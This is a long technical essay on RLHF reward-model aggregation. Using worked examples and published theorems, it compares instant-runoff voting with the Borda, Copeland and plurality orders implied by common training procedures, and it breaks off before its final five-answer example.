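# Can instant-runoff voting make a reward model less extreme than majority aggregation of human feedback?

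## Reward models, voting rules and what counts as extreme

Developers of language models train them partly on human judgments. People called annotators compare or rank a model's answers, and the developer fits a reward model, a function that gives each answer to a prompt a numerical score. Further training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Annotators often disagree, yet the reward model must give each answer a single score. In social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, combining the annotators' judgments is a kind of vote. Advocates of instant-runoff voting (IRV), a ranked-ballot rule used in Australia and Ireland, say it tends to elect moderate candidates. If they are right and the effect carries over to reward models, a developer who counted annotators' rankings by IRV could get a reward model that favours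 less extreme answers.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) gives an example in which a model has produced three answers about a political party. One calls the party fascist, one denies that it is, and one says its agenda is complicated and doesn't fit either label neatly. An annotator who dislikes the party but doesn't want to show political bias ranks the "complicated" answer first, the accusation second and the denial last. Another annotator ranks the denial first, "complicated" second and the accusation last. With a few hundred more annotators, the developer has many conflicting rankings and must turn them into one scoring function.

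### From rankings to a trained model

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The August 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still teaches it as a standard three-step process: collect human judgments, fit a reward model to them, then train the language model against it.

OpenAI's InstructGPT is a well-documented early example of collecting human feedback. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses to a prompt from best to worst. A set of responses to one prompt is called a slate. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and the team trained on the pairs rather than the full rankings. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) lists other kinds of feedback that projects collect, such as choices of the best response from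 a group, numerical scores, and choices between two responses.

The fitting step rests on a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. If r(y) is the score of response y, the probability that an annotator prefers y to another response z is

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

The formula's probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts its parameters to minimize the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the formula assigns to the recorded choices.

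The formula does not distinguish disagreement about values from noise in individual choices. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer y to z, the best-fitting reward gap for that pair alone is the logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. The gap would be the same whether all 100 annotators were nearly indifferent and each chose y with probability 0.6, or 60 firmly preferred y and 40 just as firmly preferred z. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) says the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. Even the InstructGPT contractors, who had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions, agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

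In the last step the developer trains the language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy, to produce responses with high scores. A penalty keeps it near its starting point. In the notation of Halpern and colleagues, training maximises

average of r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is the prompt, π is the policy, π₀ is the model before this stage, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new response probabilities have moved from the old ones. A larger β means a weaker penalty. Some newer methods do without the separate reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, groups them as direct alignment algorithms, which update the language model on the preference data itself. They inherit the same disagreements, but they leave no separate scoring function to inspect.

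### Where the comparison with elections breaks down

Annotators correspond to voters, the responses on a slate to candidates, and the reward model to the election result. The analogy is loose, and some of the differences matter for IRV in particular.

An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can produce an unlimited number of responses to a prompt. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) consider what the candidates might be. The candidates could be all possible settings of a network's parameters, which no human could compare. They could also be all possible responses, or probability distributions over responses, which would suit controversial questions where any one answer leaves out some relevant consideration. Most RLHF work uses only the small set of responses that an annotator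 sees. A slate is a list of candidates in this last sense, so what is on it depends partly on which responses happened to be sampled.

RLHF ballots are also incomplete. Textbook voters rank every candidate, but *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) points out that each RLHF annotator sees only a small subset of the responses, and only a small subset of the annotators sees each response. The annotators also may not resemble the people who will use the model.

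The biggest difference is that an election only has to produce a winner, while a reward model must score responses that nobody has judged. Dai and Fleisig compare this to using an election count to establish how good any new candidate would be. Halpern and colleagues add that the scores must also extend to unseen prompts and to people outside the annotator pool. Some standard tests of a voting rule lose their meaning under these conditions. For example, Dai and Fleisig see no clear equivalent of the requirement that a candidate ranked first by more than half the voters should win. Showing that IRV picks moderate winners is therefore not enough to show that it would make a reward model less extreme.

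### One set of rankings, four winners

The choice of voting rule can matter a great deal even when every annotator ranks every response on a single slate. Procaccia and Singh (2026), in their Harvard lecture notes *Voting Rules*, give an example with 100 voters and five alternatives, which correspond here to 100 annotators and responses a to e.

| Annotators | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 33 | a, b, c, d, e |
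| 16 | b, d, c, e, a |
| 3 | c, d, b, a, e |
| 8 | c, e, b, d, a |
| 18 | d, e, c, b, a |
| 22 | e, c, b, d, a |

Under plurality, the response with the most first choices wins. Response a wins with 33, although 64 of the 100 annotators rank it last.

IRV repeatedly removes the response with the fewest first choices and passes each of its ballots to the highest-ranked remaining response on that ballot. Response c has 11 first choices and goes out first, with three of its ballots passing to d and eight to e. Response b is now lowest with 16, and all its ballots pass to d, which rises to 37. Then e goes out with 30, and all its ballots also pass to d, which beats a by 67 to 33.

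The Borda score of a response is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over annotators and over the responses it is compared with. A response can score well by placing high on many ballots, even if it is not ranked first. Response b has the highest score, 0.618, followed by c with 0.610. Halpern and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, Bradley-Terry training on everyone's pooled comparisons ranks responses in order of Borda score.

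A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in a head-to-head majority vote. Here it is c, which beats b by 51 to 49 and the other three by wider margins. The Copeland rule ranks responses by how many of these votes they win, so a Condorcet winner always ranks first.

| Response | First choices | Borda score | Head-to-head wins | Fate under IRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 33 | 0.338 | 0 | out in round 4 |
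| b | 16 | 0.618 | 3 | out in round 2 |
| c | 11 | 0.610 | 4 | out in round 1 |
| d | 18 | 0.480 | 2 | wins |
| e | 22 | 0.455 | 1 | out in round 3 |

The plurality winner in this example loses every head-to-head contest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* credits Borda with noticing, in 1784, that plurality can elect such a candidate. IRV cannot, because its winner must beat at least the last remaining rival. But IRV can eliminate the Condorcet winner in the first round, as it does here.

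Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. In a 23-voter example from Conitzer and colleagues, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. IRV ranks them A, B, C, and Borda gives the reverse order.

The rules also need different data. Borda and Copeland require only the pairwise totals, meaning how many annotators prefer each response to each other one. Plurality and IRV require more, as an example with two annotators shows. If one ranks three responses a, b, c and the other ranks them c, b, a, every pair is tied and IRV removes b, which has no first choices. If the rankings are b, a, c and c, a, b, every pair is still tied, but IRV removes a because it now has no first choices. A developer who has kept only pairwise comparisons therefore cannot, in general, run an IRV count. Full rankings would be enough, provided that many annotators rank the same set of responses.

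### Positions on a line

None of these definitions refers to moderation. Calling a response moderate or extreme requires positions, and the standard way to supply them is the spatial model. In Miller's version (*The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, 2014), each voter has an ideal point in some space, and the alternatives are points in the same space. In the strict form, which Miller calls Euclidean preferences, voters always prefer the nearer of two alternatives.

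When the options lie on a single line, a weaker assumption often suffices, namely that preferences are single-peaked. This means the options can be ordered along the line so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction. A voter may still care more about distance to the left than to the right. Both of Mishra's annotators have single-peaked preferences if the "complicated" answer lies between the accusation and the denial.

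The assumption excludes many sets of rankings, including the 100 above, which don't fit any line. Whatever a voter ranks last must lie at one end of the line, so a and e would have to be the two ends. The rankings of the 33 annotators who rank a first would then fix the order as a, b, c, d, e. But 16 annotators rank b first and d second, which is impossible in that order because c lies between b and d.

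The economist Duncan Black introduced single-peaked preferences in 1948 and had reason to expect them in some settings. Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, says they occur for numerical quantities such as the legal school-leaving age, but leaves open whether they occur when people vote for candidates. It is similarly unclear whether people have single-peaked preferences over answers to a prompt. Answers about a school-leaving age fall along a line, but answers about a political party may differ in tone, accuracy and length as well as stance.

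Under Black's median voter theorem, the median voter's ideal point is a Condorcet winner when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. Any option to the right of that point loses to it because the median voter and everyone to the left, who together form a majority, prefer the median point. The same argument applies to any option to the left, with the median voter and everyone to the right forming the majority.

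A real slate may contain no response exactly at the median, in which case the Euclidean version is more useful. Let m be the median annotator's position, and suppose response x is to the left of response y and nearer to m. The midpoint between x and y then lies to the right of m. Everyone to the left of that midpoint is nearer to x, including the median annotator and everyone to the left of m, so x wins the majority contest. On a line, one response therefore beats another exactly when it is nearer to the median annotator. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) note that Black's conclusion does not extend to candidates who differ in more than one dimension.

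A primer from the University of Chicago Center for Effective Government describes a three-candidate election whose numbers fit the party example. With those numbers, 45% of annotators rank the accusation first, 25% the "complicated" answer and 30% the denial, and both outer groups rank the "complicated" answer second. The median annotator prefers the "complicated" answer, which beats the accusation 55 to 45 and the denial 70 to 30 in head-to-head comparisons. Plurality nevertheless picks the accusation. IRV doesn't pick the "complicated" answer here either, because it has the fewest first choices and is eliminated first.

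### Measuring extremeness

With positions in place, "less extreme" can have a definite meaning. For a given prompt and slate, the extremeness of a reward model is the distance between its highest-scored response and the median annotator:

extremeness = |y* − m|, where y* is the response on the slate with the highest r(y)

One way of aggregating judgments is less extreme than another on that slate if it makes this distance smaller.

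The best-known formal result in IRV's favour uses a slightly different measure of extremeness. Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2023), in *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting*, place voters and candidates between 0 and 1 and call a candidate more extreme the closer it lies to either end. They work mostly with voter distributions that are symmetric around one half, so distance from the centre is the same as distance from the median voter. The two measures differ when the pool of annotators is lopsided. If the median annotator is at 0.8, a response at 0.5 is at the centre of the line but 0.3 from the median annotator. This median is also that of the annotators, not of the public. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure aligns the model to a specific group, mostly their own contractors and researchers.

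The size of a reward model's scores is separate from how extreme its preferred answers are, since it can give a very high score to a very moderate answer. Adding 5 to every score changes neither the gaps between scores nor the predicted choices, which is why Ouyang and colleagues shift theirs so that human-written demonstrations average zero. Multiplying every score by ten changes the predicted choices by making the model far more confident, but the same response still scores highest.

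A moderate top-scoring response does not guarantee a moderate policy. Halpern and colleagues note that if training reaches its theoretical optimum, the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(β r(y)), where r(y) is the response's score. Suppose there are only two responses, a moderate one that scores 1.0 and an extreme one that scores 0.8, and the starting model gives the extreme one 80% of the time. The trained policy gives the moderate response about 23% of the time with β = 1 and about 65% with β = 10, even though the reward model and its measured extremeness are the same in both cases. The measure also considers only the top-scoring response, while the policy depends on all the scores.

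By Black's theorem, when annotators have Euclidean preferences on a line, the Condorcet winner is the response nearest to the median annotator. No rule can do better on this measure than one that always selects the Condorcet winner, such as the Copeland rule. Tomlinson and colleagues make a similar point about elections, where Condorcet methods always favour the more central candidate if voters are spread symmetrically. Under these assumptions, IRV can at best match the Copeland rule. It can improve only on rules that sometimes miss the Condorcet winner, as plurality and Borda do, so whether it would make a reward model less extreme depends heavily on which rule the developer's training procedure already applies.

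## What majority aggregation means in reward model training

The phrase "majority aggregation" loosely covers three training procedures, each of which would pick a different winner in the earlier example of 100 annotators and five responses. Pooled Bradley-Terry training fits a single reward function to all the annotators' comparisons. This ranks responses by Borda score and puts b first. Majority labelling replaces the split of votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting, which gives the Copeland rule and puts c first. Asking each annotator only for a favourite, then fitting scores to the answers, gives plurality and puts a first.

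*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) describes ordinary Bradley-Terry training as majority-based in one place and as a form of Borda voting in another, and both descriptions are defensible. For a single pair of responses, the best-fitting scores rank the first response higher exactly when more than half the annotators prefer it. With three or more responses, each response still has only one score, which is used in all its comparisons, so the best fit is a compromise that may not agree with the majority on every pair.

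When there are only two responses, the three procedures always choose the same one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company that trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Counting the same votes by another rule would not help the low-income students, because there are only two options and most voters prefer the one that leaves out the grant.

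### Pooled comparisons and the Borda order

Pooled training needs only pairwise choices, or rankings that the developer can split into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. One judge per pair is enough. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the public HH dataset has 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, and that PRISM, which focuses on conversations about values, has 27,172 from 1,500. Both datasets have one annotator per prompt.

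Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in RLHF, this kind of training ranks responses by Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it.

The proof is short. Take one prompt with n responses. Let p(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z, let σ(t) be the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for a score gap of t, and suppose the data contain every pair equally often. Pooled training looks for the scores r that minimise

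L(r) = −Σ [p(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + p(z, y) log σ(r(z) − r(y))]

with one term in the sum for each pair. If r(y) rises slightly, the term for y and z changes at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y, z), which is the predicted share minus the actual share. At the minimum, these rates must add up to zero over all of y's opponents. So for every response y,

Σ p(y, z) = Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)), summing over every z other than y

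The left side is n − 1 times the Borda score of y. Now add one half to both sides. On the right this amounts to comparing y with itself, since σ(0) = 1/2, and the right side becomes F(r(y)), where

F(t) = Σ σ(t − r(z)), summing over all n responses

F is the same function for every response, and it always increases with t. Ranking responses by reward therefore gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

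The theorem makes the idealised assumptions that there is enough data to know the shares exactly and that the annotators for each pair represent the whole pool. It also lets every response have whatever score fits best, whereas a real reward model computes scores from the text with a limited set of parameters, which can break the Borda order. Finally, the theorem assumes that every pair is equally common. Halpern and colleagues prove a version in which some responses appear more often than others. The Borda score then gives more weight to common opponents, which makes the result sensitive to clones (near-duplicate responses).

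Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule tends to select a compromise that no group strongly opposes and to rank polarising responses lower. Critics complain that this makes it favour bland options. So the usual training method already has some of the tendency that advocates of IRV hope to add.

### Majority labels and the Copeland order

The proof works for any values of p(y, z) between 0 and 1, not only shares of annotators, as long as p(y, z) and p(z, y) add up to 1. If the developer sets p(y, z) to 1 when a majority prefers y and to 0 when a majority prefers z, the left side of the equation counts the majority contests that y wins, so the fitted rewards follow the Copeland order. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) derives the Borda and Copeland results from one lemma in this way.

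The loss may have no minimum. A Condorcet winner on a slate of n responses wins n − 1 contests, so the left side of its equation equals n − 1. The right side is a sum of n − 1 probabilities, each below 1, so no finite scores can make the two sides equal. An and colleagues point out the same problem for a single pair with a unanimous label, where the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid it by adding a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores, where λ is a small positive number. The penalty adds λt to F(t), which still increases with t, so the order stays the same. The proof doesn't cover weight decay or early stopping, which developers may rely on instead to keep the scores finite.

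Majority labelling needs several judgments of the same pair, which costs more than collecting one. But Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects reduce their annotators' votes to a single majority label and treat the dissenting votes as noise.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets use a method close to majority labelling, but it can discard pairs on which annotators are split, which matters when people disagree about values. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) averages the three most similar judgments of each pair and rounds to the nearest whole number. If two annotators slightly prefer one response and the third slightly prefers the other, the average is a third of a point and rounds to zero. Majority labelling would side with the two, but *HelpSteer2-Preference* excludes pairs that round to zero from training. These made up 22% of the samples. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses a similar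 procedure, with three to five annotators per pair.

This filter removes many close contests. Suppose 65% of people slightly prefer one response and 35% slightly prefer the other. Three randomly chosen annotators will be unanimous only about 32% of the time, so the filter would drop about two thirds of such pairs. About 86% of the remaining pairs carry the majority's label. The filter rarely reverses the majority, but it leaves the reward model with less evidence about the questions that divide people most.

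### Favourites and plurality

Some projects ask for the best of several responses. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI project that trained a version of GPT-2 to continue and summarise texts, labellers saw four outputs at a time and picked the best. The team fitted a reward model in which the probability of picking y from a slate is

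exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(z)), summing over every z on the slate

Let q(y) be the share of annotators whose favourite is y. With one slate and unrestricted scores, the reward model fits best when its predicted probabilities equal these shares, which happens when r(y) is log q(y) plus a constant. It then ranks responses by their number of first choices, as plurality voting does.

Converting each pick into pairs, with the chosen response beating each of the others, and then using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss still produces the plurality result. Among the recorded pairs that compare y with z, y wins a share q(y) / (q(y) + q(z)), and scores of log q(y) reproduce those shares exactly. The Borda theorem doesn't apply because the pairs are no longer equally common. Annotators were asked only for their top choice, so one who picks a third response leaves no record of whether they prefer y to z, and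 changing the loss function afterwards cannot recover that preference.

Ziegler and colleagues gave only 5% of their queries to five labellers, so most of their slates had a single vote. The Community Alignment dataset that Zhang and colleagues released is better suited to counting votes, because 2,582 of its prompts have at least ten annotators each. Its annotators also choose one response out of four. In a separate survey, Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to pick among a balanced response, two responses at opposite poles of a value dimension, and a language model's default response. The survey shows how many people like the balanced response best, but not how many of the others would choose it over the opposite pole, which a Copeland or IRV count would need.

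Developers may collect more data of this kind. In *Beyond Pairwise* (2025), Tang and Feng argue that reducing richer feedback to pairs can distort it and lose information. They propose training losses for single-best choices and for lists of an annotator's top few, and models trained this way beat competitive baselines in their experiments. Their argument concerns how much a developer learns from each annotator. When annotators disagree, though, splitting full rankings into pairs gives the Borda order, while keeping only each annotator's top choice gives plurality, which ignores second choices.

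### Four answers on a line

An example shows how much the choice of procedure can affect how moderate the outcome is. Suppose annotators' positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the median is 0.5. Each annotator prefers whichever of two answers is closer to their own position. The available answers are at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.85.

An annotator's favourite depends on the midpoints between neighbouring answers, which are 0.25, 0.35 and 0.625. Everyone below 0.25 likes the answer at 0.2 best, everyone from 0.25 to 0.35 likes 0.3 best, and so on. Midpoints also determine each head-to-head result. For example, the midpoint between 0.4 and 0.85 is 0.625, so 0.4 wins by 62.5% to 37.5%. The Borda sum in the table is the total of an answer's shares in its three contests, and the Borda score is that sum divided by three.

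| Answer | Distance from median | First choices | Borda sum | Head-to-head wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.250 | 1.075 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 1.675 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.275 | 1.975 | 3 |
| 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.375 | 1.275 | 0 |

Plurality picks 0.85, the most extreme answer on the slate, because the three answers to its left split the votes of everyone below 0.625. Yet 0.85 loses every head-to-head contest. Pooled training and majority labelling both rank 0.4 first.

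Converting favourites into pairs is misleading here because it reverses the majority between 0.4 and 0.85. When annotators compare the two directly, 62.5% prefer 0.4. But in the pairs recorded from favourites, 0.85 beats 0.4 about 58% of the time, because annotators who pick 0.2 or 0.3 aren't counted in that comparison.

The procedures also differ below first place. Pooled training ranks 0.85 above 0.2, although 0.2 is nearer to the median annotator and is preferred by 52.5% to 47.5%. Majority labelling ranks 0.85 last. The scores below solve the equations, with each set shifted to average zero. Majority labels need a penalty (λ = 0.1) to keep the scores finite.

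| Answer | Pooled training | Majority labelling | Favourites only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.45 | −0.71 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.71 | −0.81 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 2.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 | −0.23 | −2.29 | 0.51 |

Suppose the starting model gives the four answers equally often and training reaches its theoretical optimum with β = 1. The model then gives the answer at 0.85 about 18% of the time after pooled training, under 1% after majority labelling and 37.5% after training on favourites. The majority-labelling figure depends on the penalty.

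In general, when annotators have Euclidean preferences on a line, the answer nearer to the median annotator wins each majority contest. A reward model fitted to majority labels therefore ranks all the answers from most moderate to most extreme. So if "majority aggregation" means majority labelling, IRV would not make the reward model less extreme on a line. The usual contrast between IRV and plurality is relevant only to developers who train on first choices.

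Even then, the ranking depends on how many answers annotators see at once. Suppose each annotator picks the best of three answers, and the data contain each of the four possible trios equally often. An argument like the Borda proof shows that the fitted scores rank the answers by their average share of picks. Added over the trios, those shares are 0.8, 0.775, 1.25 and 1.175, so the 0.4 answer comes first, narrowly ahead of the 0.85 answer. Showing two answers at a time gives the Borda order, and showing all four at once gives the plurality order.

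### When pooled training overrides a majority

Pooled training picked the most moderate answer in the last example, but it doesn't always. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, describe five people who rank three colours. Two rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue is the majority's favourite and beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. If a colour gets one point each time a voter ranks it above another colour, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Pooled training therefore gives red the highest reward.

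Without green, blue beats red by three to two, and pooled training also ranks blue higher. Adding green, which nobody ranks first, reverses the pooled ranking because red beats green five times and blue beats it only three times.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues find the outcome counterintuitive and want a training method that returns blue. The rankings are single-peaked on a line with blue at one end, red in the middle and green at the other end. Three of the five voters favour blue, so the median voter does too. Blue is therefore the least extreme choice when measured by distance from the median voter, even though it lies at one end of the line. Someone looking for compromise might still prefer red, which is in the middle and which nobody ranks last.

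The same thing can happen with evenly spread annotators. If the answers are at 0.45, 0.6 and 0.9, the one at 0.45 is nearest to the median and 52.5% of annotators rank it first, so plurality, IRV and majority labelling all choose it. Borda chooses 0.6, because the sums are 1.2, 1.225 and 0.575. The answer at 0.6 loses narrowly to 0.45, but it beats 0.9 by 75% to 25%, while 0.45 beats 0.9 by only 67.5% to 32.5%. Here IRV and majority labelling would both make the reward model slightly less extreme than the usual method does, with a top answer 0.05 from the median instead of 0.1.

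Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the colour example, the three people who favour blue could pretend to like red least. Blue would then win with 6 points, against 5 for green and 4 for red.

### Training with one annotator per comparison

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works well in practice if it can fail to choose a Condorcet winner. They explain that paying two people to judge every comparison would double the labelling cost, so developers usually pay one. If exactly one person judges each pair, the recorded share preferring each response is 0 or 1, and pooled training and majority labelling become the same procedure. They prove that standard training then gives the highest reward to the Condorcet winner, if there is one. They call this agreement "largely incidental" and recommend majority labelling for developers who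 collect several judgments per pair.

The result is limited because it applies to the winner according to the collected labels, which need not be the response that most people would prefer. In the four-answer example, suppose a different randomly chosen annotator judges each of the six pairs. The answer at 0.4, which is the true Condorcet winner, wins all three of its comparisons only 28% of the time. Another answer wins all of its comparisons 27% of the time, and the labels have no Condorcet winner the remaining 45% of the time.

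If a single annotator ranks the whole slate, the winner according to the labels is that person's favourite. Across many such slates, the extreme answer at 0.85 would win more often than any other, 37.5% of the time, because that is its share of first choices.

However, a real reward model doesn't fit each slate separately. It learns from thousands of prompts and tends to give similar answers similar scores. Suppose it is trained on a thousand slates much like this one, each ranked by a different annotator, and the text doesn't identify the annotator. The best it can do is match the overall shares, so the conditions of the Borda theorem hold again and 0.4 ranks first. The theorem of Xiao and colleagues describes a model that fits each slate's labels separately, but Borda is probably the better description of a model that generalises well across similar prompts, even when no two annotators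 judge the same pair.

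## Why instant-runoff voting favours moderate answers on a single line

In the earlier example with answers at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.85, plurality chose 0.85, the most extreme answer. IRV chooses 0.4, the most moderate answer, from the same annotators' rankings. The table shows each answer's share of first choices in each round, with annotators spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
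|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.250 | 0.300 | out |
| 0.3 | 0.100 | out | out |
| 0.4 | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.625 |
| 0.85 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The answer at 0.3 has the fewest first choices and is eliminated first. Its supporters are between 0.25 and 0.35, so half of their votes go to 0.2 and half to 0.4. The answer at 0.2 is then in last place and is eliminated next, and all its supporters prefer 0.4 to 0.85. The answer at 0.85 gains no votes from either elimination, because 0.4 lies between it and every annotator whose answer was eliminated.

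Tomlinson and colleagues use this slate to introduce a theorem that covers every slate, whatever its size.

### The exclusion zone

The theorem assumes that annotators' positions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that each annotator ranks the answers from nearest to farthest, and that there are at least three answers. If at least one answer lies between 1/6 and 5/6, so does the IRV winner. The winner's extremeness, measured here as its distance from the median annotator, is then at most 1/3.

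A region with this property is called an exclusion zone. Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2025), in *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting*, define it as a set of positions such that, if any candidate stands in the set, the winner must come from the set, however ties are broken. They show that a given rule's zones nest inside one another. If two zones each contained a position that the other lacked, candidates at those two positions would both have to win a contest between them, which is impossible. Each rule therefore has a single smallest zone, and the smaller it is, the more strongly the rule favours the positions inside it.

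The proof for IRV is short. IRV removes answers one at a time, so an outside answer can win only if at some point a single answer is left inside the zone and IRV then removes it. Call its position x, and suppose first that there are still answers on both sides of it. The nearest on the left is at l, which is below 1/6, and the nearest on the right is at r, which is above 5/6. The answer at x is the favourite of everyone between the midpoints (l + x)/2 and (x + r)/2, so its share of first choices is

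(x + r)/2 − (l + x)/2 = (r − l)/2 > (5/6 − 1/6)/2 = 1/3

The position x cancels out, so it doesn't matter where in the zone the last moderate answer is. When three or more answers are left, at least one has a share of 1/3 or less. The moderate answer has more than 1/3, so IRV removes an answer outside the zone.

Suppose all the other remaining answers are on one side of x, say the right. Then everyone to the left of (x + r)/2 ranks x first. Since x is at least 1/6 and r is more than 5/6, that midpoint is above 1/2, so x has an outright majority. The last moderate answer therefore survives every round and wins.

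The theorem fails for any smaller symmetric interval. With answers at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the first-choice shares are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, so IRV removes the answer at the median. The winner is 0.3 from the median, and moving the outer two answers towards 1/6 and 5/6 brings that distance arbitrarily close to 1/3. Under the theorem, IRV avoids the outer sixths of the line, but it doesn't always choose the best answer available.

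Condorcet rules favour moderate answers more strongly than instant-runoff voting does. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that the smallest exclusion zone for Condorcet rules is the median position alone, because an answer at the median always wins. Majority labelling has the same property.

The theorem also depends on there being a moderate answer on the slate. If there is none, IRV still picks the answer nearest the centre, but that answer may be extreme. When there are answers on both sides of the centre, the innermost answer on each side has more than a quarter of the first choices, while all the answers further out on that side have less than a sixth between them. The outer answers are therefore eliminated first, and the last round is a majority vote between the innermost two, which the one nearer the centre wins.

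IRV can select a moderate answer only if the language model produces one. If the answers fall at random and evenly along the line, the chance that none of k answers lies in the zone is (1/3)^k, which is about 3.7% for three answers and 1.2% for four. The chance could be much higher if the model's answers all lean the same way.

### Why plurality has no such zone

Under plurality, adding answers can make almost any position win. With answers at 0.05 and 0.5, the first gets 27.5% of first choices and the second gets 72.5%. If answers at 0.55, 0.7 and 0.85 are added, the answer at 0.05 keeps its 27.5% because its nearest neighbour is still 0.5. The answer at 0.5 falls to 25%, and the new answers get 10%, 15% and 22.5%. Plurality now picks 0.05, while IRV eliminates 0.55, then 0.7, then 0.05, and picks 0.5.

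Tomlinson and colleagues prove the general version. For any set of answers, and any answer in it that isn't at 0 or 1, adding more answers can make that answer win under plurality by crowding its rivals until each has a smaller share than it does. The proof only requires that the distribution of annotators is continuous and that there are some annotators everywhere along the line, so the distribution need not be even or symmetric. Tomlinson and colleagues note that plurality could even elect a far-right candidate when 99% of voters are on the far left, if enough candidates split the left's votes.

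This matters to a developer only if such slates occur in practice. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore also ask where the winner tends to be when the candidates' positions are drawn at random from the same uniform distribution as the voters'. As the number of candidates grows, the distribution of the plurality winner's position approaches the uniform distribution, so plurality ends up no more moderate than picking an answer from the slate at random.

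The proof bends the line into a circle. No position on a circle is special, so the plurality winner is equally likely to be anywhere. Cutting the circle back into a line changes the vote shares only of the answers next to the cut, and when there are many answers, those are very unlikely to decide the result. The winner is the answer that happens to have unusually wide gaps on either side. Its share is close to (log n + log log n)/2n, where n is one more than the number of answers. With 100 answers, that is about 3% of first choices.

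Under IRV, by contrast, the chance that a slate has no answer in the zone shrinks towards zero as slates grow, and so does the chance that an answer outside the zone wins.

### How far the winner usually is from the median

Few developers would ask annotators to rank a hundred answers. For three answers placed at random, Tomlinson and colleagues worked out the exact distribution of the winner's position under plurality and IRV. The variances are 23/540 and 25/864 respectively, so plurality's is 1.472 times as large. The table below adds the same calculation for the other two rules discussed so far. Its last column is the square root of the variance, a typical distance between the winner and the median annotator.

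| Rule | Training procedure with this order | Variance | Typical distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | Majority labelling | 0.0250 | 0.158 |
| IRV | None of the usual ones | 0.0289 | 0.170 |
| Borda | Pooled Bradley-Terry | 0.0315 | 0.177 |
| Plurality | Favourites only | 0.0426 | 0.206 |

A developer who trains on favourites would benefit much from switching to IRV, which closes more than three quarters of the gap in variance between plurality and the best possible rule. Switching from pooled training would reduce the typical distance by only about 4%, and switching from majority labelling would increase it.

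Tomlinson and colleagues also simulated elections with more candidates, running a million trials each for three, four and five candidates and 100,000 trials for 100 candidates. Under plurality, the winner's position has two peaks, one on each side of the centre, which move outwards as the number of candidates grows. Under IRV, a candidate in the outer sixths of the line wins only when every candidate is there. Exact formulas are hard to derive beyond three candidates because the number of cases grows exponentially for plurality and even faster for IRV.

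### Does pooled training have a zone?

Since pooled training follows the Borda order, comparing IRV with Borda is more useful for most developers. Tomlinson and colleagues leave open whether Borda has a moderating effect in their setting, though they cite some computational evidence that it does. A five-answer example shows that Borda has no moderating effect in the sense of an exclusion zone.

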